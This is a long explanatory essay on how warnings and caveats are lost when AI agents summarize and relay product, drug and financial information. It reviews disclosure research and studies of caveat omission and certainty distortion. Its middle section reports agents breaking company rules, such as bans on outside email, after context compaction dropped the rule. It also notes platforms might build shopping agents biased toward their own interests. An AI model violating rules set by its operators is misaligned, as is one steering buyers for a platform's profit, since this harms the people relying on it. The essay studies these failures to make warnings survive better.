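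A longer trial was less encouraging. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) studied daily smokers who weren't ready to quit. After three months, graphic labels had made cigarettes less appealing and prompted more thoughts of quitting, but hadn't changed quitting rates or the number of cigarettes smoked. The two results are compatible if pictures mainly help people already close to quitting. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 37 earlier experiments, found that pictures worked better than text on most outcomes, but these were mainly attention, emotions and intentions, which are easier to change than a habit.

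Nearly all of these trials compare a better warning with a worse one. They measure the benefit of improving a warning, which can be much smaller than the harm of losing it altogether. An exception is *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures* (Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), in which 100 young people in Florida smoked a waterpipe in two 45-minute sessions, one with a pictorial warning on the device and one without any. The warning reduced puffing and exposure to toxicants, though the trial was too small and brief to show whether the effect would last. The recordings of doctors' visits discussed above also compare a warning with no warning, but less rigorously. Patients in those recordings who heard nothing about side effects often believed there were none.

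The experiments weaken the claim that disclosure is useless, but they don't show that disclosure works as lawmakers usually write it. Participants in the drug trials had agreed to look at the material, whereas the software shoppers were free to ignore it and did. Short texts with concrete numbers and a comparison can work once they have people's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that disclosures rarely get that attention.

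### Disclosures that make things worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and suggest its value. Estimators read the suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy.

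In one condition, the researchers paid both advisers and estimators when the estimators guessed accurately. In the other two, they paid advisers when the estimators guessed high, but disclosed this to the estimators in only one. Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected, and that some may have felt exaggeration was fair once they had warned the estimators. The estimators would have found it hard to ignore a number once they had heard it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Their answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions. Telling students that the suggestion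 came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer made no significant difference.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, whereas a doctor with a conflict of interest may be biased without knowing it. Evidence from disclosure laws is mixed too. According to a summary in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts law on drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Few patients probably looked up the payments in Massachusetts, so prescriptions there may have fallen because doctors disliked the publicity.

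A shopping assistant that says "We may earn a commission" is making this type of disclosure. Disclosing the commission may not lead a language model to exaggerate, but the people who design its ranking might feel licensed to do so. The buyer learns that a bias may exist but gets no help correcting for it. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. An assistant could similarly show a recommendation from a source without the commission, but only if the earlier agents have told it about the commission. The disclosure therefore still needs to survive, even though it protects people poorly by itself.

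### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue means that people notice or heed warnings less because they have encountered so many. Repeated warnings become familiar and attract less attention. People also learn from false alarms that a warning rarely matters. When several warnings appear together, the serious one may be hard to find, as with the akathisia warning in the Medication Guide.

Tobacco research shows how repeated exposure over years changes a warning's effect. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 study by Borland and colleagues of smokers in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. Both graphic and text warnings lost some of their effect over time, though Canada's kept theirs better than the UK's. Another study in the review found that smokers in Canada and Mexico noticed pictorial warnings more as time went on. Warnings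 therefore often lose effect with repetition, but not always, and their design appears to affect how quickly this happens.

Hospital software is a more extreme case. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the alert didn't apply to the patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed twenty alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

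Agents could make warning fatigue worse. A person in a shop might read the labels on two jars, but an agent that compares forty products and repeats two warnings for each would show the buyer eighty warnings. Agents could also reduce fatigue by showing warnings only for the products the buyer is seriously considering. Fatigue is no reason to remove warnings earlier in the chain, because a warning in a data field takes up nobody's attention until an agent shows it to a person.

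It would also be a mistake to drop a warning because most users ignore it. Few shoppers have a child with a milk allergy, so click data might show that almost nobody opens the allergen panel, even though those who do are the people it was written for.

### Exact wording or adapted wording

Once a warning is on the list of those to keep, someone has to decide whether agents may rephrase it. Exact wording has the clearest legal advantage. If a rule fixes the text, a business that reproduces it in the right place can show that it complied, while one that paraphrases has to argue that its version was equivalent. Exact wording is also easier to check.

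Requiring exact wording also prevents a company that profits from the sale from choosing how to phrase the warning, which matters even when nobody lies. The payday lenders' shops accurately advertised a fee of about $15 per $100. But when Bertrand and Morse surveyed 185 borrowers by phone, about half didn't know the APR, and many of those who gave an answer put it close to the fee, at around 15% or 17%. If a lender's agent "simplified" a rate of 443% into "$15 per $100", the statement would be accurate but would hide how the loan compares with a credit card.

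Large retailers could face a similar temptation. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review), law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn that platforms may build shopping agents that favour the platforms' interests, and that this bias may be harder to detect than a salesperson's. Models can also soften a text when nobody wants to mislead, so allowing even an honest company to rephrase warnings carries some risk.

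The case for adapting warnings starts with the weaknesses of standard texts. A warning in English may be useless to a buyer who reads only Spanish. Much of a standard disclosure is irrelevant to any one person, and the relevant part may be hard to understand. The payday borrowers had already received the legally required APR, but presenting the same cost differently still changed what some of them did. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomized survey in which alternatives to the standard leaflet, including drug facts boxes, helped people understand side effects.

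Supporters of personalized disclosure would go further and give different people different information. In *Personalized Law* (2021), Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat argue for legal rules, including disclosure rules, that vary with the individual. In most such proposals, a business or regulator would do the tailoring and would need a great deal of data about each person. Busch, in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, would have the buyer's own agent do the tailoring, using machine-readable information from sellers. He calls this model "agentic disclosures" and sees an early version in the EU's digital product passport, a file on a product's materials, manufacture and repair that will become mandatory for various product categories between 2026 and 2030.

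Busch rejects relaxing sellers' duties whenever an agent is involved, because buyers would then depend on the quality of their particular agent. His own proposal reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, since a poor agent might still filter out the word "milk" and the parent would have no way of knowing. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo notes that people may trust agents too much or be unable to assess their performance. He suggests that the law may need to hold some agents to a higher standard, such as a fiduciary duty to act in the user's interest. That duty would make it easier to trust agents to adapt warnings.

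The experiments favour better standard texts, but they don't show that free adaptation, in which a model composes a new warning for each user, would do as well. In the payday study, every borrower in the dollar group received the same printed figures, which researchers had prepared in advance. The drug facts boxes followed a written handbook and used data from the regulator's reviews. A fair test of free adaptation would have to compare the model's warnings with the best fixed version.

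Some details are risky to adapt at all. *Words or numbers?*, a review of ten randomized studies of medicine leaflets, found that people overestimate the risk of side effects when it is described in words instead of numbers. European leaflets use "common" for anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 patients, and many readers imagine something far more frequent. An agent that replaced "3%" with "common" would frighten some people away from a useful drug. A summary that keeps only the benefits can mislead in the other direction. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, recommends showing benefits and harms side by side so that patients can weigh them against each other.

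For most warnings, the sensible compromise is to pass the original text unchanged through every relay and let only the last agent adapt it. That agent can add a translation, a total in dollars or a sentence about the buyer's allergy, while the original stays available for checking. If the hazard is severe and the agent doesn't know whether the buyer is affected, the agent should show the warning. Manufacturers or regulators could also write and test several versions in advance, for example in different languages, and let agents choose among them. A program could check the chosen version as easily as a single fixed text.

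The table below applies this reasoning to common kinds of warning. The standards for fixed wording and for severe hazards rest mainly on law and the size of the possible harm, because no trial cited here measured what happens when those warnings disappear. A warning that fits more than one row should meet the strictest standard among them.

| Kind of warning | Standard to apply | What an agent may adapt | Why |
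| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text fixed by law, such as a Proposition 65 notice | Verbatim survival and delivery | Nothing in the text; it may add an explanation | A paraphrase may break the rule, and exact text is easy to check |
| Severe hazard for a minority, such as an allergen or a choking risk | Survival of meaning, with every hazard named exactly; delivery before purchase | The surrounding sentence, if the law allows | Average effects hide the harm to the few people at risk |
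| Prices, fees and interest rates | Verbatim survival of figures and units; delivery before the person commits | It may add totals and comparisons | Bertrand and Morse found that adding up fees in dollars reduced borrowing |
| Benefits and side effects of a medicine | Survival of meaning, with exact numbers and with benefits and harms together; delivery before the decision | Layout and language | Schwartz and Woloshin found better choices with clear data, though the cause may be content or format |
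| Limits on the evidence, such as "not shown to prevent heart attacks" | Survival of meaning at full strength; delivery beside the claim it qualifies | The wording | Brief explanations changed choices by 12 to 19 percentage points |
| Conflict of interest | Verbatim survival; delivery with the recommendation | It may add independent advice for comparison | Cain and colleagues found that disclosure alone can backfire |
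| Long contract terms | Verbatim survival in the data; delivery of the terms that affect this buyer | A summary, with the full text available | Almost nobody opens the full text, but an agent can read it |
| Routine precautionary statements, such as "may contain" | Verbatim survival in the data; delivery to anyone who may be affected, including when the agent doesn't know | Prominence, if the law allows | Constant repetition causes fatigue, but deletion could harm the people who rely on the statement |

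## How a single AI summary loses a warning

In the almond butter example, the catalogue agent wrote "shared facility" where the merchant had named peanuts, milk and soy. Researchers can study this kind of loss by giving a model a text that contains a caveat, asking for a shorter or reworded version, and checking what is left of the caveat. The most informative experiments so far used privacy restrictions, company policies and the hedges in scientific and medical writing. None used an allergen label, so applying their results to product warnings takes some guesswork.

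### Facts survive better than restrictions

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that agents write at a handoff. The researchers wrote 36 short office scenarios on topics such as scheduling, HR and medical administration. Each mixes facts the next agent needs, such as a time or a decision, with caveats about how to use the information. Of the 72 caveats, 24 limit the audience ("Only tell the coordinator I am unavailable"), 24 forbid a disclosure, 14 mark something as uncertain and 10 record that somebody spoke in confidence.

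An LLM judge, GPT-5.5 Thinking, graded each caveat in the note as preserved (1.0), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). The survival score for a note with n caveats is the average of these grades:

σ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The judge scored the task facts the same way. Its grades matched human labels 92% of the time on 100 items.

In the catalogue agent's record for the jar, "Contains tree nuts" keeps the label's first sentence and scores 1.0. "Shared facility" weakens the second sentence and would probably score 0.35. The average would be 0.68, even though the record drops the word "milk".

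| Summarizing model | Caveats, no hard cap | Caveats, 40-word cap | Caveats, 25-word cap | Task facts, 25-word cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |
| A flagship model, not named | – | – | 0.526 | 0.983 |

In 25-word summaries, all four models kept nearly every task fact but lost a large part of the caveats. The flagship model scored lowest, but with only 36 notes, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.64. It may be no worse than the smaller models, but it is not clearly better.

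Most of the lost caveats were omitted rather than weakened. In the three smaller models' notes, the judge marked 25% to 39% of the caveats as absent and 1% to 7% as weakened. It marked no task facts as absent. When a caveat was lost, a reader would usually see no trace of it, not even a vague mention that might prompt a question.

The type of caveat also mattered. Under the 25-word cap, limits on the audience and bans on disclosure scored between 0.68 and 0.87 with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Expressions of uncertainty scored 0.48 and 0.38, and notes that somebody had spoken in confidence scored 0.29 and 0.08. The last two types had few examples, so their exact scores are unreliable, but the gap is wide. If the same gap exists for product warnings, an instruction such as "Not for children under 3" should survive better than "may contain peanuts".

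The source texts averaged only 29 words, but notes written under a 25-word cap were still much shorter, by 45% with GPT-5-mini and 64% with DeepSeek, measured in tokens. Without a hard cap, most notes were longer than the source. A model can drop a caveat even when it has room for it. When DeepSeek could write freely, its notes were 63% longer than the source, yet 11% of the caveats were missing and another 10% were weakened.

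Because Wang and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, they repeated the test on 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by other researchers. Short free-text summaries there scored 0.28 on restrictions and 0.95 on task facts, a much wider gap. The PrivacyLens texts are still partly synthetic, and each contains only one restriction.

### What a weakened caveat is worth

The score of 0.35 for a weakened caveat is a convention, but another experiment by Wang and colleagues provides a rough check on it. They kept the sensitive information in the note, varied only the wording of the restriction, and counted how often the next agent disclosed the information. Each count is out of 48.

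| Wording in the note | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

"Use discretion" reduced disclosures by 20% to 49%, depending on the model, but by only 8% to 35% when paraphrased disclosures also counted. Based on these reductions, 0.35 is about right or slightly high for a caveat this vague. Politeness did little harm, since even "please consider" worked well once the sentence included what not to do.

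This experiment measured whether software obeys an instruction, and a parent reading a vague allergen warning may react differently. But in many chains, the next reader is another agent. For the shopping agent, "shared facility" is roughly equivalent to "use discretion". Both signal that something is sensitive without giving the detail the agent would need to act.

The next agent cannot be relied on to restore a missing caveat either. Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 notes that models had written from sources with the restriction removed and with no hint about privacy in the prompt. Only three added any restriction.

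### Tighter budgets and different summarizers

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested compaction in longer sessions and measured what the agent did afterwards. At the start of a session, the agent reads a company rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. It then works through unrelated tasks until the software compacts its history. Finally, somebody asks it to do what the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so the main result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

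Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of sessions overall. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Models that were never given the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so one compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

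When Chen cut the summary budget from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words is far too short for an agent's working notes, but it is a normal length for a line in a list of products. The shopping agent's line on the almond butter has eight. Even with 300 words, which was ample space for a one-sentence rule, 12% of the summaries left it out.

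Chen tested whether long sessions alone could cause the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long session without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it received a summary with the rule removed, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations, at least for this model.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 sessions in each cell:

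| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The violation rate averages 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's (the rows). Averaged by agent (the columns), it ranges only from 29% to 55%, so the summarizing model mattered more than the agent. The agent still made a difference in the top row. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did, probably because it is more cautious about such requests even without a rule. That row doesn't support Chen's stronger claim that violations track the summarizer and not the agent.

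GLM's good record also depended on the surrounding software. When Chen used a ready-made summarization component from LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions. A company therefore can't assume that a summarizing model that did well in one test will keep warnings in a different product.

The method of shortening also matters. In one comparison, deleting the oldest text led to violations in 38% of sessions, while summarizing with a language model led to violations in 26%. A method that always kept the beginning and end of the history led to none, because the rule was at the beginning. Cutting the end off the almond butter listing would lose its warning, which comes last.

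The result that applies best to product warnings is that compaction affected some types of rules much more than others. Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. Training can lead a model to follow a general norm that the summary leaves out, but not a policy that exists only in the text. Similarly, a model might warn people about mixing bleach and ammonia even if the product page didn't mention it, but it can't reliably list the allergens handled in one factory unless the text includes them.

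### When the words change strength

An omission is fairly easy to spot if someone has the original text. A change in strength is harder to spot, because the summary still has a sentence on the right subject. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in text rewritten by models in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. In one of their examples, a radiology report lists a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray shows, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gives the disease as the explanation.

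Belem and colleagues call this certainty distortion, a change in how sure a text sounds when a model rewrites it with the aim of keeping its meaning. If c(x) is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the change between the original x₀ and the model's version x₁ is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means the new version sounds more certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of text pairs in which δ isn't zero. Because c(x) can't be measured directly, GPT-5.4-mini compared the two texts, without being told which was the original, and chose the more confident one or called a tie. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory answers counted as ties.

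Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. These are the lowest and highest rates of distortion for each task:

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Rewrite the finding as news | 44.3% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
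| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% (GPT-5.4-nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |

These rates include very small shifts. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one text was clearly more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. In a check with 129 volunteers, people agreed little about certainty, though the judge matched their average opinion better than a typical volunteer did. An older classifier, used as an alternative judge, found distortion in 25% to 36% of the scientific paraphrases and only 6% to 13% of the radiology ones. The headline figure of 75% is best read as the share of sentences with any detectable shift, and the share with a shift that would matter to a reader is probably much lower.

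Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, which was roughly balanced on scientific text, and Llama 3.3, which was balanced on scientific text and lowered certainty more often in radiology.

Whether greater certainty weakens a warning depends on the sentence. If "may contain milk" becomes "contains milk", the hazard is overstated, but an allergic family still avoids the product. Changing "may help some patients" to "helps patients" removes the hedge that served as the warning. Added certainty is therefore most dangerous in statements about the limits of evidence. Flat statements such as "Contains: tree nuts" are more at risk from the rarer shift towards uncertainty, which would produce "may contain traces of nuts". Radiology's plain observations resemble labels more than scientific claims do, and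 most models made confident radiology sentences less certain in fewer than 16% of cases.

Larger models weren't reliably better. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. It rose slightly from 44.3% with GPT-5.4-nano to 46.1% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of cases and lowered it about twice as often. On radiology paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.4% against 29.1%), and GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (19.0% against 11.1%). Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these and may behave differently.

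When given whole documents, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. For full radiology reports, the rate was 2% to 5%. Belem and colleagues consider these results preliminary because they haven't checked the document-level judge against human opinion.

A claim can be limited by its scope as well as its certainty. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who found that language models' summaries of scientific studies often omit details that limit a study's scope and so overgeneralize its conclusions. If "the drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 65" becomes "the drug lowers blood pressure," the sentence may sound no more confident, but it has lost one element of a warning, who is affected, and a 70-year-old reader can no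 longer tell that the finding was about younger people.

A summary can make a doubtful source look reliable without strengthening any single claim. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had Qwen2-7B summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which contained false or misleading health information. Both tentative and confident words became less frequent in the summaries. A model missed one of the 64 misleading videos when it was given the full transcripts, but 32 when it was given the summaries. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries removed emotional and conversational cues and made the videos seem more coherent and authoritative.

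### Tests on actual warnings and disclosures

A direct test would ask a model to summarize documents containing statutory warnings, then check which elements of each warning survived. No published experiment of this kind has been found for drug labels, financial risk warnings or product warnings. Researchers have asked chatbots to simplify official drug-safety documents and reported that the key messages survived. That is encouraging, but a simplified document can keep the key messages and still lose individual warnings.

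Lee and colleagues come closest to testing this with financial disclosures. They took 300 texts from the quarterly reports of S&P 100 companies, covering three quarters of fiscal 2025. Each text was the section, required by US securities rules, in which managers discuss the company's results. GPT-5.4-mini compressed each one to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad.

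Lee and colleagues also split the texts into single facts and sorted them into headline facts, which carry the main news; context facts, which qualify it with caveats, comparisons or offsetting developments; and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. Summaries that short have to leave out nearly everything, but context's share would have stayed at 25% if they had cut all types of fact equally.

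The reading models reached a different verdict from the summary than from the original in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they reread the original. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context facts to summaries that had changed the verdict, 37% of the verdicts returned to the original. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored only 16% to 19%. Missing context was therefore part of the cause, though most of the changed verdicts stayed changed after it was restored.

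The study provides only limited evidence about legally required risk warnings, because its context facts include ordinary comparisons with last year's sales as well as caveats, and standard cautionary language may well have been classed as boilerplate. The readers were also models, not investors. The effect was milder for transcripts of companies' calls with investors, which were shorter, so the summaries kept most of the context.

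For medicines, the available studies mostly test what a chatbot says when someone asks about a drug. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, answers from Copilot contained a median of 61.1% of the relevant information, and answers from Gemini 73.8%. Both chatbots' answers to the question about precautions were their least complete but most accurate. An evaluation that checked only for errors would have ranked these answers first, even though they left out much of what a patient needed.

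*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications* covered three drugs, and experts judged nearly all the instructions incomplete. The instructions for tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, left out serious side effects including thyroid cancer, although the drug's US label has a boxed warning about thyroid tumours. In both studies the chatbots seem to have answered from their own knowledge or a web search rather than summarizing a supplied label. The results therefore show that safety information is often missing from what patients read, but not that an AI intermediary removed it.

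*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions about official FDA drug labels. A model could pass by finding a warning when asked about it, but still leave that warning out of a summary.

### Why summaries leave caveats out

Lack of space only partly explains the loss. Chen's results with shrinking budgets support this explanation, but it doesn't account for why summaries drop caveats first, or for DeepSeek's omissions in notes that were longer than the source.

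Wang and colleagues tested the more specific idea that models treat times, names and decisions as the substance of a text, and caveats as framing around it. If so, labelling the caveats as instructions instead of context should protect them. The researchers changed only that label, across 36 scenarios, two word limits and two models. The survival score changed by between −0.07 and +0.07, with no consistent direction, and they dropped the claim. The result rules out the idea that models rely on the label to tell substance from framing. Models might still recognize a caveat from its wording and discount it whatever the label, which this experiment couldn't detect.

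A simpler possibility is that the models kept what the next task seemed to need. Wang and colleagues wrote their scenarios so that the next agent needed the facts to do its job but not the sensitive information. When they compared facts with caveats, they were therefore also comparing useful text with text that looked unnecessary for the job. Chen similarly attributes the loss to summaries designed to keep a task moving, which have no obvious place for an old rule. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including GLM's different results with different software, but it is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues told the models more forcefully what to prioritize, Qwen3's score rose by about 0.13, but DeepSeek's didn't reliably improve.

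Shortening accounts for some changes in certainty, since "may" and "the evidence suggests" are easy to cut, but there are probably other causes. When Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in about half of them. Random variation in the models' output doesn't explain the changes either, because distortion increased when the models always chose the most probable next word. Belem and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with each scientific claim. Their answers had almost no relationship with how they changed the claim's certainty, so agreement doesn't seem to explain the changes.

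Models may change the certainty of findings when rewriting them because they have learned the habits of each kind of writing, including the confident tone of science news. Human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the same findings by the same measure, well below the models' rates, though the journalists worked under different conditions. Alternatively, training on people's preferences may reward answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite evidence for this from question answering, but nobody has shown that it causes the shifts in rewriting.

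For medicines, training text may also bias models toward omitting warnings. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared how often Wikipedia articles and research abstracts mention what a drug treats with how often they mention who must not take it. Across 574 drugs, these sources mentioned 29% of the sampled uses but only 16% of the sampled contraindications, while official FDA labels covered the two about equally. A model trained on thousands of such articles could easily learn that a normal description of a drug omits contraindications.

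Rayeed and colleagues also found that when a passage stated the contraindication, models used it to answer questions as well as they used a stated benefit. They tested question answering rather than summarizing, but the result suggests that models lose these warnings when choosing what to include, not because they fail to understand them. For the almond butter, that choice came at the first relay, when the catalogue agent wrote a single record for all possible shoppers.

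## How losses add up over several relays

Most of the experiments in the previous section tested a single relay. Information about the almond butter goes through three, and a chain whose agents also compact their notes could easily have ten. A loss rate that looks tolerable in one relay can become serious over ten, though it doesn't always.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each relay keeps a warning with probability s, whatever happened at the other relays, and no relay restores a warning that has gone. The chance that the warning survives n relays is then

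P(n) = sⁿ

A relay that keeps 95% of warnings sounds fairly safe, but after five such relays only 77% of the warnings remain.

Warnings with several elements are more likely to fail, because losing any one element counts as a failure. If a warning has four elements and each independently survives a relay with probability 0.99, the whole warning survives one relay 96% of the time (0.99⁴) and five relays 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). But the elements may not be independent. If all four are in one short sentence that summarizers keep or cut as a unit, the warning survives five relays about 95% of the time.

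The formula also assumes that every warning is equally likely to survive. In practice some are much sturdier than others. Suppose that half of all warnings never fail and the other half survive each relay with probability 0.8. The average survival rate at the first relay is 0.9, which would predict 59% after five relays. The true figure is 66%:

P(5) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66

| Assumption | 1 relay | 3 relays | 5 relays | 10 relays |
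| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every warning survives each relay at 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| Four elements, each surviving at 0.99 | 96% | 89% | 82% | 67% |
| Every warning survives at 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| Half never fail, half survive at 0.8 | 90% | 76% | 66% | 55% |

The last two rows match after one relay but differ by 20 percentage points after ten. In the mixed case, the fragile warnings disappear early, so later relays handle mostly sturdy ones. The sixth relay passes on about 95% of the warnings it receives. The curve flattens even though no agent has become more careful. The flattening isn't good news for the fragile half of the warnings, since only a third of them are left after five relays.

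When relays differ in how reliably they keep a warning, the least reliable one has the most effect on whether it survives the chain. In Chen's compaction tests, described in the previous section, 88% of summaries kept the rule when they could use 300 words and 23% kept it when they could use 15. If a warning passed through one relay of each kind, and the two acted independently, it would survive about 20% of the time. Making the 300-word relay perfect would raise that only to 23%, but giving the 15-word relay 300 words would raise it to 77%.

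### Why a later agent can't put the warning back

The formula assumed that a lost warning stays lost. If a second jar of almond butter came from a factory that also processes sesame and wheat, the catalogue agent could write "shared facility" for both jars. The shopping agent would then have the same text about two products with different risks. However intelligent it was, it could not work out from that text which jar could harm the child with the milk allergy. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

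An agent can still restore what it can work out or look up. Almonds are tree nuts, so it can recover that part of the label from the product's name. It could also reread the merchant's page if it has a link and permission to open it.

Guessing at a missing warning is riskier. An agent that added "may contain peanuts" to every almond butter might often be right, but it would also label jars that don't need the warning and still omit the milk warning. The buyer couldn't tell a guessed warning from a copied one. In any case, Wang and colleagues found that models seldom add a missing restriction unprompted.

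### Chains of people

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling since Frederic Bartlett's experiments in the early twentieth century. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) applied the method to information about risk. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then talked about it with a second person, who talked with a third, and so on through up to ten people. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations and followed each one along the chains.

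In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Thirteen of them reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven units, two of which also reached the end, so two of the five units in the final message were not in the first.

Across all the chains, a unit's chance of disappearing was high at the first two positions and then settled at around 20% per step. The early losses may have been higher because fragile details went first, or just because the early speakers had more to remember. Because losses compound, even at the steady 20% rate, a unit that got past the early positions had about a one in five chance of lasting seven more steps.

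The general impression of danger lasted better than the details, so someone at the end of a chain might well have believed that triclosan was dangerous without being able to say why. Negative statements about triclosan lasted longer than positive ones, and people who considered it riskier were somewhat more likely to drop the reassuring statements and keep the alarming ones. The chains' messages also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's. By the tenth, this had risen to 87%.

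That is a poor outcome for an allergen warning, because the child's family needs the word "milk" much more than a general sense of unease. AI chains also may not share the bias towards alarm. In the human chains, the direction of the bias partly depended on the speaker's opinion, and agents built to recommend products might favour the reassuring statements instead.

Nurses' shift changes are a more practical comparison. In a small pilot study in 2005, Pothier and colleagues passed information about 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handovers. When the nurses relied on speech alone, they lost all of the information within three handovers. When they took notes, 31% of it was still correct after five, equivalent to an average of about 79% kept at each handover. When they also passed on a typed sheet, they lost very little.

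An AI agent has the previous agent's text in front of it, so the difference between the notes and the typed sheet is more relevant than speech from memory. Each nurse who took notes rewrote the patient's details, while nobody had to rewrite the typed sheet as it passed along the chain. An agent that paraphrases an allergen label is doing what the note-takers did, even if more accurately.

*Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008) also lists speech-only handover as a risk, because memory is limited and information is lost at every handover. It cites several reports that a minimum data set, a fixed list of what each handover must include, improved the exchange of information. But a standardized format for ambulance crews and emergency departments didn't make the information more accurate, so a form alone doesn't guarantee a faithful handover.

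### Repeated translation and rephrasing

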